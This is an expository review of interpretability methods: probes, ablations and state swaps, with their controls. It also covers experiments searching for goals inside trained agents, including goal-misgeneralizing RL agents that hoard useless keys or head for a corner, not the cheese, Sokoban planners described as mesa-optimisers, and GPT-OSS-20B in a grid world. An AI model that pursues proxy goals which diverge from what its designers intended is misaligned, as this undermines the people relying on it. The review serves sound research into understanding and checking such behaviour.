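The human selectors are especially important because their taste may have unintentionally favoured tidy hidden units in a way that a score for reaching a goal would not. People tend to like symmetry. It appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before anything resembled a skull, and later features built on it. Visitors also had reason to prefer pictures with interesting offspring, which indirectly favours networks in which a small change has an orderly effect.

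A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley supports this explanation. They used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human selectors to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the networks that originally produced the pictures. Kumar and colleagues conclude that searching without a fixed goal may matter more than the choice of algorithm. A maze robot evolved for a fixed score is closer to Woolley and Stanley's networks than to the Picbreeder skull, so the comparison gives little reason to expect the robot's units to be tidier than those of a robot trained by gradients.

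The domain is also very simple. The networks have no recurrent connections or memory, and they take no actions. Still, the result shows that near-identical outputs can come from very different internal structure, so inferring that structure from behaviour alone is risky.

### What happens when training rewards tidy structure

Gradient descent can produce more regular units if the loss function encourages them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tried to compress each hidden unit's map into two numbers and then reconstruct it. They trained the picture network to minimise

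picture error + weight × reconstruction error

The training method favours simple, regular maps because they are easier to reconstruct. The hidden units of a butterfly network trained with it looked much more orderly than those of an ordinary copy. The method also helped a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn division modulo 97. The transformer reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it otherwise needed.

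Gradient-based training can therefore avoid fracture. But the added term explicitly trains the hidden units to have a particular property, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same structure.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tests whether a network's internal structure affects later learning. The paper's example is a network that computes |x| by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the sum then passes through one shared weight, changing that weight alters the slope on both sides, so training on positive numbers can also correctly update the output for negative ones. If the network has learned each side separately, training on one side does not update the other in this way.

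The picture networks were trained on one region only, for example to open the skull's mouth and close it again, 30 times over. The Picbreeder networks preserved the rest of the picture better than gradient-trained networks in all four tasks that matched their structure. When the change was a large X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot.

The four matching changes came from adjusting single weights in the Picbreeder networks, which might have given those networks an unfair advantage. But the Picbreeder networks also forgot less on two changes made by an image-editing model, although some other edits that Lehman and Stanley tried worked less well. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks by gradient descent to reproduce both a Picbreeder network's picture and the distances between its internal patterns. These networks forgot less than ordinary copies, which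 suggests that the structure gives some protection regardless of how the weights were set. Both follow-up studies share authors with the original paper, so neither is an independent check of its claims.

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained a recurrent network for specialisation even more directly. The network had to store two bits. For each bit, a pulse on one input switched it on, a pulse on another switched it off, and an output had to stay at 1 or −1 according to the latest pulse. Tomoda and colleagues divided the units into two groups and added a loss term that penalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing one group's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's.

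The groups share no information if each stores a different one of two independent bits, but they share 2 bits if both store both. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards keeping one bit in each group. The networks trained with it performed well and developed clearly separate functions.

A score for correct outputs doesn't require this separation. One network could keep each bit in its own self-exciting loop, with only pure units. Another could have only conjunctive memory units, with four that inhibit one another, one for each combination of the two bits. To read the first bit, it would add the activities of the two units for the combinations in which that bit is on and subtract those of the other two. Both networks would get a perfect score, so something else must determine which one training produces, such as the starting weights, the search method, or noise.

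Tomoda and colleagues also found that the two groups' activity separated earlier in training than their connections did. By the end, the separation was clear in the activity but only moderate in the connection weights, so looking for modules in the weights alone could underestimate how far the work was divided between the groups.

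## What a probe can and cannot show when neurons mix variables

The usual way to find out what a network stores is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a variable from the network's internal activity. A very small network shows how a probe can mislead in both directions. It steers a robot through a T-maze with two rules. Let a be the last arm the robot visited (+1 for left, −1 for right) and b the current rule (+1 for "repeat", −1 for "alternate"). The correct next arm is then the product ab. Just before the junction, three hidden units have the activities

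h = (a, b, ab)

and the robot goes left if the product unit is positive and right if it is negative. By then the arm unit and the rule unit no longer affect the turn.

| Last arm | Rule | Arm unit | Rule unit | Product unit | Next arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | repeat | +1 | +1 | +1 | left |
| left | alternate | +1 | −1 | −1 | right |
| right | repeat | −1 | +1 | −1 | right |
| right | alternate | −1 | −1 | +1 | left |

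### When decoding is too easy

A linear readout of these units can produce all 16 labellings of the four conditions, so a linear probe can decode any two-valued variable defined on those conditions. Suppose an experimenter suspects that the robot has a special goal that is active only when it has just left the left arm and has to alternate. The arm unit minus the rule unit minus the product unit equals 3 in that condition and −1 in the other three. A probe that computes this value will detect the supposed goal perfectly, even though nothing in the network uses such a goal.

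Testing the probe on new trials doesn't help, because those trials repeat the same four conditions. Fitting is even easier with many units. A linear probe on 50 units can match any yes/no labels for 51 activity patterns, unless the patterns all lie in one hyperplane.

A probe may score perfectly on new data for a trivial reason. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that told two tasks apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of a model because the tasks used different words. Interventions, however, had their largest effect at one early layer.

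### When a test misses a variable the network uses

A probe for the last arm will find the arm unit. Every choice the robot makes depends on the last arm, since changing a while keeping b the same reverses the turn. But if the experimenter sets the arm unit to zero after the network has computed the product, the robot turns exactly as before, because the network has already used the unit. The unchanged turn therefore doesn't show that the robot ignores the last arm. Zeroing the unit before the network computed the product would have ruined the robot's choices, so the result of an intervention on a recurrent network can depend on its timing.

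Averaging a unit's activity is no better. The product unit's sign flips with the rule, so its activity averages 0 after a visit to either arm. By the classical definition, it has no selectivity for the last arm, even though it is the one unit that controls the turn.

Suppose the network has discarded the arm unit and kept only b and ab. The last arm is still recoverable, because b × ab = a, but recovering it is an exclusive-or problem again. If the four conditions are equally common, ordinary logistic regression gives both units a weight of zero and predicts at chance. A nonlinear probe would succeed, but it could also compute the next arm from the arm and rule units of a network that had never combined them. Decoding the next arm with such a probe therefore wouldn't show that the network had computed it.

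Holding out whole conditions, as Bernardi and colleagues did, is a stricter test, but it can miss a variable that the network encodes. On "repeat" trials, the arm unit and the product unit have identical values, so a standard linear probe trained on those trials to read the last arm gives them equal weight. When the probe is tested on "alternate" trials, the two units have opposite signs and cancel, so it performs at chance even though the arm unit encodes only the last arm.

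Methods that look for the largest patterns in the activity can also miss features the network has learned. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and linear, the other highly nonlinear. It reported both perfectly on new data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. An experimenter who plotted the main axes of variation would have seen little sign of the nonlinear feature.

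Lampinen and colleagues also note that networks can compute exclusive-or through codes that no transformation converts into one another. In the maze, one network might have a unit that is active when the last arm was left and the robot must repeat it, and another that is active when the last arm was right and the robot must alternate. It would go left if either unit is active. A second network might have units for the other two combinations and go right if either is active. Both would make every turn correctly, but the last arm can be recovered from the first network only when the robot is about to go left, and from the second only when it is about to go right. Comparing the networks' activity would therefore understate how similarly they behave.

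### Controls for a successful probe

The first control is an untrained network with the same wiring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to photographs of people, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple probe on a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. It proposes running the same analysis on many randomised networks and counting how often they match the trained one. If the probe does better on a trained controller than on each of 19 random ones that receive the same sensor readings, p is 1/20. This would show that training made the variable easier to read, which can happen without the network using it at that point.

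Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of neurons.

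| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer could have scored almost as well by memorising.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control fixes one tag per word and so rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains the disagreement by arguing that a high control score need not come from the probe, since the activity may already contain what the control requires. In a maze, any activity that reveals the robot's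 place also reveals a random label attached to that place.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem with two controls. Its probes predicted which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early a state was. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for a maze robot is to shuffle the route labels among visits to the same place. If the probe scores above that baseline, it is reading information about the route that the place alone doesn't provide.

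A third control is to probe for a variable that the task makes irrelevant. If a probe reads the colour of the start box, which never matters, as well as it reads the last arm, then being able to read a variable is poor evidence that the robot uses it. The comparison is fair only if the robot saw both equally long ago, since a colour still in view is easy to read from almost any network. The cleanest version keeps the variable the same and changes only whether it matters, as Lin and colleagues did when they made the left side always correct.

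Experimenters also need trials that separate the goal from the route, the position and the next action. Suppose they train a probe to tell east from west destinations in the plus maze, using journeys that start in the north arm, then test it on journeys from the south arm at matched positions and headings. The probe will stay accurate if the activity encodes the destination, but it will get every answer wrong if the activity encodes the next turn, because the turns are reversed from the south. A score near 50% could mean that the network encodes both or neither.

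A probe cannot distinguish two goals if its training labels are the same for both. In the platform game of Langosco and colleagues, "heading for the coin" and "heading for the right-hand end" were true on the same training levels, so a probe trained there for one would be identical to a probe for the other. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a more general version of this point. They ask how anyone could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more specific version of it, such as winning by a certain margin, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. That seems too strong when there are two definite candidates and the experimenter can move the coin. But the experimenter still has to supply the candidate goals, because a probe won't identify new ones.

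Finally, base rates matter when an agent prefers some paths. If a robot goes left on 80% of trials, a probe that always answers "left" is right 80% of the time. Averaging its accuracy on left trials and on right trials gives 50%, which is a better measure. For sequences, the baseline should also account for repeated moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted an agent's upcoming moves on a grid. Their best probe got five moves right 7.3% of the time, which they compared with 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1% for random guessing among four directions. But if the agent repeated its previous move three quarters of the time and began in each direction equally often, always answering "up" five times would score 0.25 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 7.9%. Their 66% accuracy for a single move is much harder to explain this way.

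### Removing what the probe found

A natural next step is to delete the direction the probe relies on and see whether behaviour changes. If z is the hidden state and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

z ← z − (z·w) w

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, did this to a puzzle-solving network with two recurrent states, one updated more often than the other. Linear probes could read many properties of its solutions, including whether its path through a maze validly joined the start to the goal. They judged this with 92–96% accuracy, though always answering "valid" would also do well if most paths were valid. Deleting the probes' directions did about as much harm as deleting random directions.

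Rodrigues and Kang conclude that readable directions need not be the ones the network depends on. They are right, but the result doesn't show that the network ignores the variables. Deleting the arm unit in the T-maze example also has no effect, and the relation between the rule and product units still encodes the last arm. A network with 512 dimensions has plenty of room for other copies of a variable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the similar point that many probes can reach the same accuracy through different directions.

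Sometimes the deletion does change the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activity into features and ranked them by how important they were to a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output much more often than deleting the same number of random features or features that mattered only to the probe.

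Random directions may be too weak a control for a positive result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations depended on a cue in the prompt. In the model that the cue affected most, a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced most of the effect of the direction fitted to the real labels. Comparison with random directions matched to the activity's overall spread barely revealed this problem. Interventions therefore need a shuffled-label control as much as probes do.

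### Swapping whole hidden states

The experimenter can instead change the whole mixed pattern at once. They find two trials in which the robot has the same position, heading and sensor readings but a different history, copy the activity of every hidden unit from one trial (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the robot continue.

In the T-maze example, suppose the recipient is a "left, repeat" trial, with state (+1, +1, +1), and the donor is a "right, repeat" trial, with state (−1, +1, −1). After the swap the robot goes right, as it should if it uses the last arm. Changing the arm unit alone would give (−1, +1, +1). The robot still goes left in that state, which never occurs naturally because its third value is not the product of the first two.

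If the donor's choice differs from the recipient's, the possible outcomes are these.

| After the swap, the robot | What this implies |
|---|---|
| makes the donor's choice | The hidden state carries the difference between the histories, and the robot acts on it. |
| keeps its own choice | The robot relies on its body or surroundings, or new sensor input has overwritten the swapped state. |
| drives badly or chooses at random | The state and the surroundings probably don't fit together, so the test shows little. |

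The experimenter should also swap states between trials with the same history. If that changes the robot's choice, the swap itself is disruptive.

A successful swap doesn't show which variable the robot uses, because it replaces the whole state. The experimenter can narrow the possibilities by using donors that differ from the recipient in one variable at a time, and by choosing when to swap. Suppose the rule signal appears only at the junction and the experimenter swaps the states before then, when they can't yet encode which arm is correct. If the robot goes to the donor's last arm under "repeat" and avoids it under "alternate", it must be using the last arm or something equivalent, such as the last turn.

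Rodrigues and Kang also swapped states between puzzles. In Sudoku, copying the slower state from a donor puzzle pushed the answer towards that puzzle, and even overwrote some of the recipient puzzle's given digits. This is good evidence that the state carries information about the particular puzzle. In mazes, copying the faster state cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth of 16 steps onwards. This large drop could also come from a mismatch between the state and the new maze. Ruling that out would require showing that the new paths resembled the donor's.

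### Swapping part of a state

To find which part of the hidden state carries a variable, such as "last arm", researchers often propose a simple algorithm that uses that variable. They then learn a transformation of the hidden state, adjusting it until swapping only one of the new coordinates changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the variable would change the algorithm's output.

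This test is uninformative if the transformation is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. In experiments, they perfectly matched an algorithm for working out who received an object in a sentence to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear transformations, the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Restricting the test to linear transformations therefore helps, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is one of the things the experimenter wants to find out.

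Linear transformations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap can link a direction the network never uses to one that steers its output. The unused direction in its example is an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. The same can happen in the maze if the network has an extra unit, also without outgoing connections, that is at +2 when the start box is white and −2 when it is black. A new coordinate can then be defined as the sum of this unit and the product unit. If the recipient trial has a white box, the donor trial has a black one, and both are about to end in a left turn, copying the donor's sum into the recipient lowers the recipient's sum from 3 to −1. The swap divides the change equally, so each unit falls by 2. The product unit goes from +1 to −1 and the robot turns right, which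 makes the colour appear to control the turn even though the robot has never used it.

One way to catch this is to look at ordinary trials, where the sum is positive with a white box and negative with a black one, whichever way the robot turns. If the sum controlled the choice, its values in those trials would already lie on the side that produces the choice the robot makes.

The other check is deletion. Sutter and colleagues found two directions in a language model that let them control whether it seemed to carry the one in two-digit sums. Deleting both lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model didn't need them. The researchers acknowledge that a network can compensate for a deleted part, which is a general weakness of deletion tests. The pattern on ordinary trials is therefore the more useful check.

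A whole-state swap avoids this problem because it requires no fitting. Its result is less specific but also less likely to arise by accident. The more specific answer may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. It found that several algorithms fitted the same network, and that a single algorithm fitted different parts of it.

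### The same dispute in neuroscience

Lampinen and colleagues describe a long-standing objection in neuroscience that it is logically invalid to infer what a brain represents from what a decoder can read. In the monkeys that remembered pairs of objects, for example, a decoder could identify both objects just as well on trials the animals got wrong as on trials they got right.

Many researchers, including Lampinen and colleagues, use a practical standard in which activity counts as a representation of something if a decoder can reliably read that thing from it and if changing the activity alters behaviour in the expected way. The unused arm unit fails this standard, but the sum of the box colour and the product unit would pass, because a decoder can read it and changing it turns the robot. The standard therefore also needs the check on ordinary trials.

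In a simulated recurrent controller, a few lines of code can copy the complete state from one trial into another. Nobody can do this with an animal's brain, although Babl and Sigurdsson could silence a mouse's hippocampus for one phase of a trial.

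## Experiments that look for goals inside trained agents

Experimenters mostly find the goals they test with probes and swaps by watching agents in settings where two goals that coincided in training lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues did this with the coin and the cheese, and with an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered this agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape.

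Another of their agents earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worth nothing. It was pursuing keys as a goal, though they had only been useful for opening chests.

In a repeat of the coin experiment described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

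A single agent can also contain two goals. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned a direction (move right) while the critic had learned a location. Probing that agent's predicted reward could therefore reveal a goal that doesn't control its behaviour.

### Predicting preferences from training

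Brown and Young tried to predict what an agent would seek from its training history. Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids with about a fifth of the cells walled off. The goal was one of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps, and 96 then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. They later trained 190 more agents to include cases where a second, worthless object was present. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with a new colour or shape, for 100 episodes per pair.

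Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour when it chose the yellow gem. Both studies trained convolutional networks with PPO, so which feature matters more probably depends on the particular shapes and colours. Features of the first goal kept their value to the agents after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

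Brown and Young's model explains these effects by giving each object a value V:

V = φ · S w

Here φ marks the object's features with ones, and w holds ten numbers that change during training. The matrix S stays fixed and sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much it affects the others. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to about 1/τ, where τ is a constant, by changing w as follows:

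w ← w + [ (1/τ − V) / |Sᵀφ|² ] Sᵀφ

Suppose 1/τ is 1, all values start at zero, and S treats the features equally and separately. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross values of 0.5 each. A black cross is already worth 0.5, so training on it next adds only 0.25 each to black and cross. The agent should now prefer a red ring to a black ring, even though its latest goal was black. Reversing the order of training would reverse the preference.

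In the fitted version, features differ in strength. According to its published matrix, about two thirds of the value an agent learns to give a red cross goes to the shape and one third to the colour.

The model uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Excluding near-ties, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, close to the roughly 90% achieved by scores fitted to each agent's own choices. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two goals better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored training order did almost as well, so order has a real but small effect.

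The goals in these results are only descriptions of behaviour, because nobody looked for the ten numbers inside the networks. Each training history also had only one run. The networks had no recurrent connections, so we can't learn from the study how a memory would affect an agent's preferences.

### Moving an agent by editing its activity

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese from the fork where the two routes split, predicted its choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".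 The agent therefore seems to have had two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

Halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activity at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

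They could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But along the direct path to a chosen square, it took the right step with an average probability of only about 0.65. At that rate, it would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Editing all 11 channels raised the average to about 0.70, and moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

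The edits changed where the cheese appeared to be, not the agent's goal. An agent with a fixed preference for cheese would respond the same way if someone moved the cheese. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. This weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese, but often by making it act as if there were none. To change the goal itself, an edit would have to stop the agent from going to the cheese while leaving its information about the cheese intact.

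*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. Its agents went to the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. They followed the resemblance, which could lead them away from the place they were supposed to reach.

### Agents that plan a route

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent agent that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in search and no training target for its plans. The agent's network has three layers, each with a grid of activity that matches the 8-by-8 board, and it updates the layers three times before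 every move.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself. Their predictions also improved when the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

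To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the agent's activity along the short route, and the vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | With random probes | Box's route | With random probes |
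|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Such an edit can easily succeed even with a random probe. For the agent's own route in layer 3, the results of the five random probes had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, which implies that at least one of them succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. With only two routes available, almost anything that disrupts the short one can send the agent along the other. The box results in layer 3 are more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

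In all of these cases, only the agent's route changed. The boxes still ended up on targets, so its goal stayed the same.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a similar network's hidden state. They found that most had a recognisable meaning, so they could read the plan without a probe.

| Channels | Number | What they concern |
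|---|---|---|
| Future paths of boxes | 20 | Route |
| Future path of the agent | 10 | Route |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 | Route |
| The agent's next action | 8 | Next step |
| Positions of targets, boxes and the agent | 8 | Location, including the goal's |
| Unclear | 21 | Unknown |

It is unclear whether splitter cells in rats signal a route, a destination or the next turn, whereas this network keeps much of that information in separate channels. Editing the next-action channels changed the agent's action in about 99% of attempts, and editing the channels for box and agent paths did so in 88%. For the agent's movement, edits based on probes worked in only 21% of attempts, compared with 53% for edits to the matching channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

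The path channels also show conjunctive coding that nobody explicitly trained. A unit in a "down" channel is active if a box will be pushed down from that unit's square, so it signals both a place and a direction. Training only had to supply the direction, because the network's design already gives each channel a unit for every square of the board.

The network also has a kind of memory. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from its latest input. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Since the board is always in view, the network was carrying forward its own earlier calculations. Li and colleagues' maze agents are a better example of memory for a route, because they couldn't see the whole maze. When the experimenters randomised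 only the part of the hidden state that matched the route, the agents took as long to find their way as they would have from a fresh start.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the weights and worked out how the plan forms. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative activity at obstacles spreads back along a path and erases it, and where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

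Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for internal search is strong. They also argue that the network's values differ slightly from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. The activity in the path channels doesn't reflect that penalty. The agent favours short routes because short paths usually connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

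### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues looked for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. At each step the model received a text map of a grid showing the agent, the walls and a goal square, reasoned about it, and chose one of four moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model chose worse moves as grid size and wall density increased, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

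In the most revealing test, the model fetched a key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. Without a door the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt is another possible cause, since it explained at length how keys work and stressed that the agent must have one to open a door. The behaviour resembles that of the agent that hoarded keys, but it may not come from a fixed preference.

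They also report that the key lowered the success rate on the two-route grids from 75.5% to 71.4%. With about 100 pairs of runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues examined what the model represented by taking its activity at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what a cell contained from this activity and the cell's coordinates, then applied it to every cell to produce a map. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The map was coarse, in that it usually included the true positions of the agent and the goal but also labelled neighbouring cells as agent or goal. The cell rated most likely to contain either one was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids.

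After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map from its activity fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the layout towards representing the immediate choice. However, the next move was almost decided by the time the model had finished reasoning. The evidence for longer plans is weaker, because repeated moves are easy to predict.

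They treat the decoded map as the model's beliefs and ask whether its wrong moves would be right on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. But some wrong moves would be right on any map, because one or two of the four possible moves usually are. The model's moves also fit the true grid better, with 86.9% right on the true grid and 82.5% right on the decoded map. If the decoded map captured the model's beliefs accurately, it should fit the moves better than the true grid does. The map is probably an imprecise reading of information that the model has more exactly.

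Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and goal improved the fit, but it would have improved the fit for almost any agent, because more moves count as correct when there are more candidates.

Interventions were inconclusive. Copying a single layer's activity from a grid with a different agent or goal position never changed the model's move (0 of 456 attempts). Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is much like giving the model a different grid.

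The prompt had already named the goal that these probes locate, and the goal was always the square marked G. The probes therefore can't distinguish a representation of where G is from a representation of where the model is going. A test that would begin to separate the two is to apply the map probe to the grids with a useless key and check whether it labels the key as a goal on the runs where the model went to it.

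The experiment also doesn't test memory, because the model saw the whole grid at every step and needed nothing from earlier steps. Arghal and colleagues chose this setup partly because an attempt with a hidden map had failed. When cells appeared only as the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and walking into walls, even with its past moves in the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and headed for known dead ends.

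### The case against reading goals

A probe learns from differences between trials, so it can't find a goal that never changes. The Sokoban agent always tries to put boxes on targets, and its activity need not contain any signal for that goal. The goal could lie entirely in the weights that start a path at each target.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights, using up to 1,000 small linear networks that had each learned one of two classification tasks. They trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but neither kind did better than chance. They argue that a goal can be realised in so many ways that its traces in the weights are indistinguishable from those of other goals.

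This can happen even in a tiny network. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w1, then by a weight w2, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. It outputs "yes" for positive inputs if the weights have the same sign, and for negative inputs if their signs differ. The task is therefore an exclusive-or of the two signs, so a linear probe that reads the two weights across many such networks would perform at chance. Multiplying the weights would reveal the task, but the equivalent calculation is harder to find in larger networks.

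Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether one classifier could read the weights of networks it had never seen and tell which task each had learned. Running a network is a much easier way to find out, since one positive input is enough to show its task. Rajcic and Søgaard's result would be surprising if their networks had only one layer of weights, because those weights give the direction in which the network separates the two classes. Bush and colleagues worked on a much easier problem, training their probes on the activity of a single network as it played. Their interventions show that this problem can be solved for routes.

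Several of the sceptics' points still hold. A probe that works on one agent may fail on another with the same goal, so every agent would need its own labelled trials. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. As long as cheese is the only yellow thing around, nothing inside the mouse has to represent cheese. When something else is yellow, an agent like this may pursue that instead, as did the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

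Animals don't need a separate representation of each goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who recorded mouse neurons that tracked how far the animal had progressed towards its next goal, whatever that goal was. Someone who searched those neurons for a particular destination could miss what was guiding the mouse.

They point out that behaviour is also limited as evidence of goals. In a maze without cheese, every path serves the goal of finding cheese equally well, so watching the mouse can't show whether it has that goal. Although they deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, they accept that attempts to measure it can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

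### What a goal representation would have to do

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give two properties that most formal accounts of goals share. A goal steers behaviour towards whatever makes achieving that goal more likely, and it combines systematically with other goals and with new knowledge. Psychologists test the second property by devaluation. If experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place, a rat that stops going to the old place was pursuing the water, while a rat that keeps going there was following a habit.

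By this standard, the cheese channels hold knowledge that an agent would use to pursue a goal, and the Sokoban channels hold plans that follow from a goal and a board. Neither study found a part of the network that could be changed to give the agent a new goal while its knowledge stayed the same.

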